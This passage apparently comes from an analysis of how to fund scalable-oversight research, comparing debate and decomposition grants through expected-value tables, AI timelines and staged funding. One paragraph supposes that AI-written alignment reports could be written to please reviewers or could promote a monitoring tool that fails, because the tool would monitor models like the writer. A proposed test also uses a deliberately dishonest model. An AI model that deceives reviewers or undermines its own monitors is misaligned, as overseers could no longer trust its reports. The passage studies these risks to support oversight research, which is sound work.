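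If no other funder wants the decomposition project, the last figure in its column is 0.6 instead of 0.3. Its product then doubles to 0.024, which ranks it above the other grant. The two grants are equal when the last figure is 0.525.

The last row is the easiest of the four to investigate. Finding out whether decomposition works could take years, while finding out whether AISI, Schmidt Sciences or a company would fund a particular project takes a few conversations. Applicants can say where else they have applied and what they would do if everyone refused. AISI has asked for this kind of evidence. Its Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, sought research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant has a reason to claim this, so the funder should also check with the other funders.

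Whether research would have happened without a grant is also usually a matter of degree. A grant often brings a result forward by a year when another funder would have paid for it later. The grant's value then depends on whether developers make an important decision during that year, such as how to supervise the next generation of models.

Assuming equal benefit may undervalue decomposition. Monitoring might stop working once models are clever enough to evade it, while a good form of debate might keep working because the critic gets stronger along with the model it criticises. The two grants would be equal if success with decomposition were worth 1.75 times as much, and decomposition would be ahead at twice the benefit. But the funder's estimates of benefit and probability must refer to the same kind of success. The 0.2 might be a fair guess for a method that helps people supervise models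 slightly better than themselves. If the extra benefit comes from supervising far stronger models, the funder needs the probability that the method works on those, and the experiments on widening gaps between judge and model give little reason to think it is as high. If it were half as high, doubling the benefit would leave the expected benefit unchanged.

Time matters more for decomposition because it needs more work before it is ready. In the next table, only the chance that each method is ready in time changes.

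| Time before the method is needed | Ready in time (decomposition, alternative) | Decomposition | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Medium | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Long | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.027 |

The alternative is five times better if there is little time and barely better if there is a lot. More time alone doesn't reverse the ranking. The table also leaves out the effect on other funders, who have fifteen years to pay for the same research if the world does. Longer timelines therefore raise the second factor and lower the fourth.

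The third decimal place in these results is not reliable. If each of the eight guesses in the first comparison is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, independently of the others, there is roughly a 30% chance that the true order is the reverse of the calculated one. The calculation is still worth doing because a funder can use it to see which disagreement to look into. For example, someone who believes Wentworth will put the first figure at 0.02 instead of 0.2, and no realistic change to the other three would offset that.

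It also leaves out what others learn from a failure. If a careful experiment showed that dividing questions is no better than taking more votes, AISI, Schmidt Sciences and several companies could all spend their money on something else. But the experiment would have to be good enough to convince them, and Ought's experiments with small trees were not.

### Short timelines and automated researchers

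Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and that basic research often takes many years, or even decades, to produce something people can use. Leaders of AI companies have given earlier dates. Those Arb Research collected for full automation of AI research and development include mid-2027, March 2028 and a range from 2028 to 2035. A three-year grant awarded now would end in late 2029. Company leaders have commercial reasons to give early dates, but a funder who thinks those dates have even a one in four chance of being right should want something useful from a grant well before its third year.

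Automated research makes this comparison harder because it could also speed up work on safety. Google DeepMind already has a team working on automating alignment research. If AI systems can soon run the experiments themselves, a grant that pays people to run them by hand buys very little. Much of the research on debate looks easy to automate, because a program can run the debates and score the judge. An AI system could try hundreds of debate formats in the time a small human team takes to try five.

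The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for experiments that resemble the published ones, and weaker for work that needs people. Recruiting engineers to review code, or training judges for several weeks, takes about as long however clever the researcher is. So does collecting questions whose answers will only become known later, such as whether a new finding will replicate. A funder could pay for these now and leave much of the rest to be done later at a fraction of the price. A set of 500 hard questions, with expert arguments on both sides and answers that become known over the next two years, would be just as useful to an automated researcher as to a human one.

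When AI automates research, someone must still check the results. Suppose a company's AI systems produce 500 research reports a month, and a person needs two days to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 1,000 days of work, or about 50 full-time reviewers. If a debate could reduce each report to a single disputed claim that takes an hour to check, about three reviewers would be enough. Without a method like this, the company will either hold back most of the reports or accept them on trust.

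Accepting AI-written reports on trust is especially risky in alignment research. A report may wrongly make a new monitoring tool look effective, and there is often no known correct answer to check it against. The model that wrote the report might be mistaken, or might have learned to write reports that reviewers like. In the worst case, its goals would favor a tool that doesn't work, since the tool is meant to monitor models like itself. People can catch some of these problems by repeating the experiment, much as Lean catches errors in a proof, but repeating it doesn't test the argument for why that experiment is the right one.

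So automated research reduces the value of funding more oversight experiments and increases the value of having an oversight method that works. These effects apply at different times, so they don't simply cancel. Before automated researchers do most of the work, people will need at least a modest method to check any better ones those researchers propose. This favours simple tools that could be ready within a year, such as a critic for research reports with rules that stop it from winning by exaggeration. It counts against a seven-year plan for deep trees, which would make sense only if the company dates are badly wrong.

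Automated research reports are also a realistic test of the idea, because they are long and technical and matter to the companies that receive them. Researchers could plant errors in some reports, give the reports to reviewers with and without the help of a critic or a set of subquestions, and count how many errors the reviewers miss in each case.

### A grant in stages

Much of the uncertainty in the first comparison is about whether the method works, and a funder can pay for some evidence on that before committing the rest of the money. Instead of a single $2 million grant, it could offer $400,000 for nine months, then $1.6 million if the results meet a standard set in advance. The funder would specify which results count, which Open Philanthropy did not do in its condition for renewing Ought's first grant.

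The first stage could include three of the cheapest tests that earlier experiments have left undone:

1. Measure how fragile the best arguments are on a few hundred real oversight questions, half of them about code and half about research reports.
2. Give the same judge equal amounts of extra computation in the form of more votes, a critic, or subquestions answered separately, and vary the number of levels.
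3. Repeat the second test with a model that divides the work dishonestly.

Small tests can miss real differences between methods. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in wrongly approved answers from 20% to 10%, researchers need about 200 faulty answers for each method. To detect a fall from 20% to 15%, they need about 900. Xu and colleagues' test of subtasks on deception was far smaller.

The funder and the researchers would then agree on something like this before the work starts:

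| Result after nine months | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer than a third of the questions have arguments that 200 debates could settle | End the work on debate, except in fields where the arguments were sturdy |
| Subquestions do no better than extra votes | End the work on decomposition, and continue with critics if they did better |
| Subquestions help with an honest model but not with a dishonest one | Pay for three more months to try one fix, then decide |
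| Subquestions reduce wrong approvals by ten points against a dishonest model, and more levels help further | Release the $1.6 million |

The exact thresholds are debatable, and another funder might accept five points, but it is more important to choose them before anyone has seen the data. Ought didn't do this with its film reviews.

Staging can change the comparison with the alternative. Keep the invented figure of 0.2 for the chance that decomposition works. Suppose the first stage gives a pass to 80% of methods that work and 20% of those that don't. The project then passes with a probability of

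0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32,

and the funder expects to spend $400,000 + 0.32 × $1.6 million, or about $912,000. It has kept 80% of its chance of success for 46% of the cost. Per dollar, the grant is now about 1.75 times as good as before, which is almost exactly the gap between the two grants in the first comparison.

The funder could also stage the alternative, but this would help it less. A project with an even chance of working is more likely to pass the first stage, so the funder saves less money by staging it. With both grants in stages, the alternative would be about 1.3 times as good per dollar instead of 1.75. Staging is most valuable when research will probably fail but the funder could find this out early.

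Funding the research in stages also has drawbacks. The best researchers may not leave a secure job for nine months of funding, and a team that would lose its salaries after a failed test has a reason to make the test easy. The funder can reduce both problems by promising six months of pay after a negative result, as long as the team publishes its data. It can also have someone outside the project, preferably a person who expects it to fail, write the dishonest divisions and hold the answers. A pause between stages would waste time, which is a bigger problem if timelines are short, so the funder should set aside the $1.6 million at the start and promise a decision within two weeks of the results.
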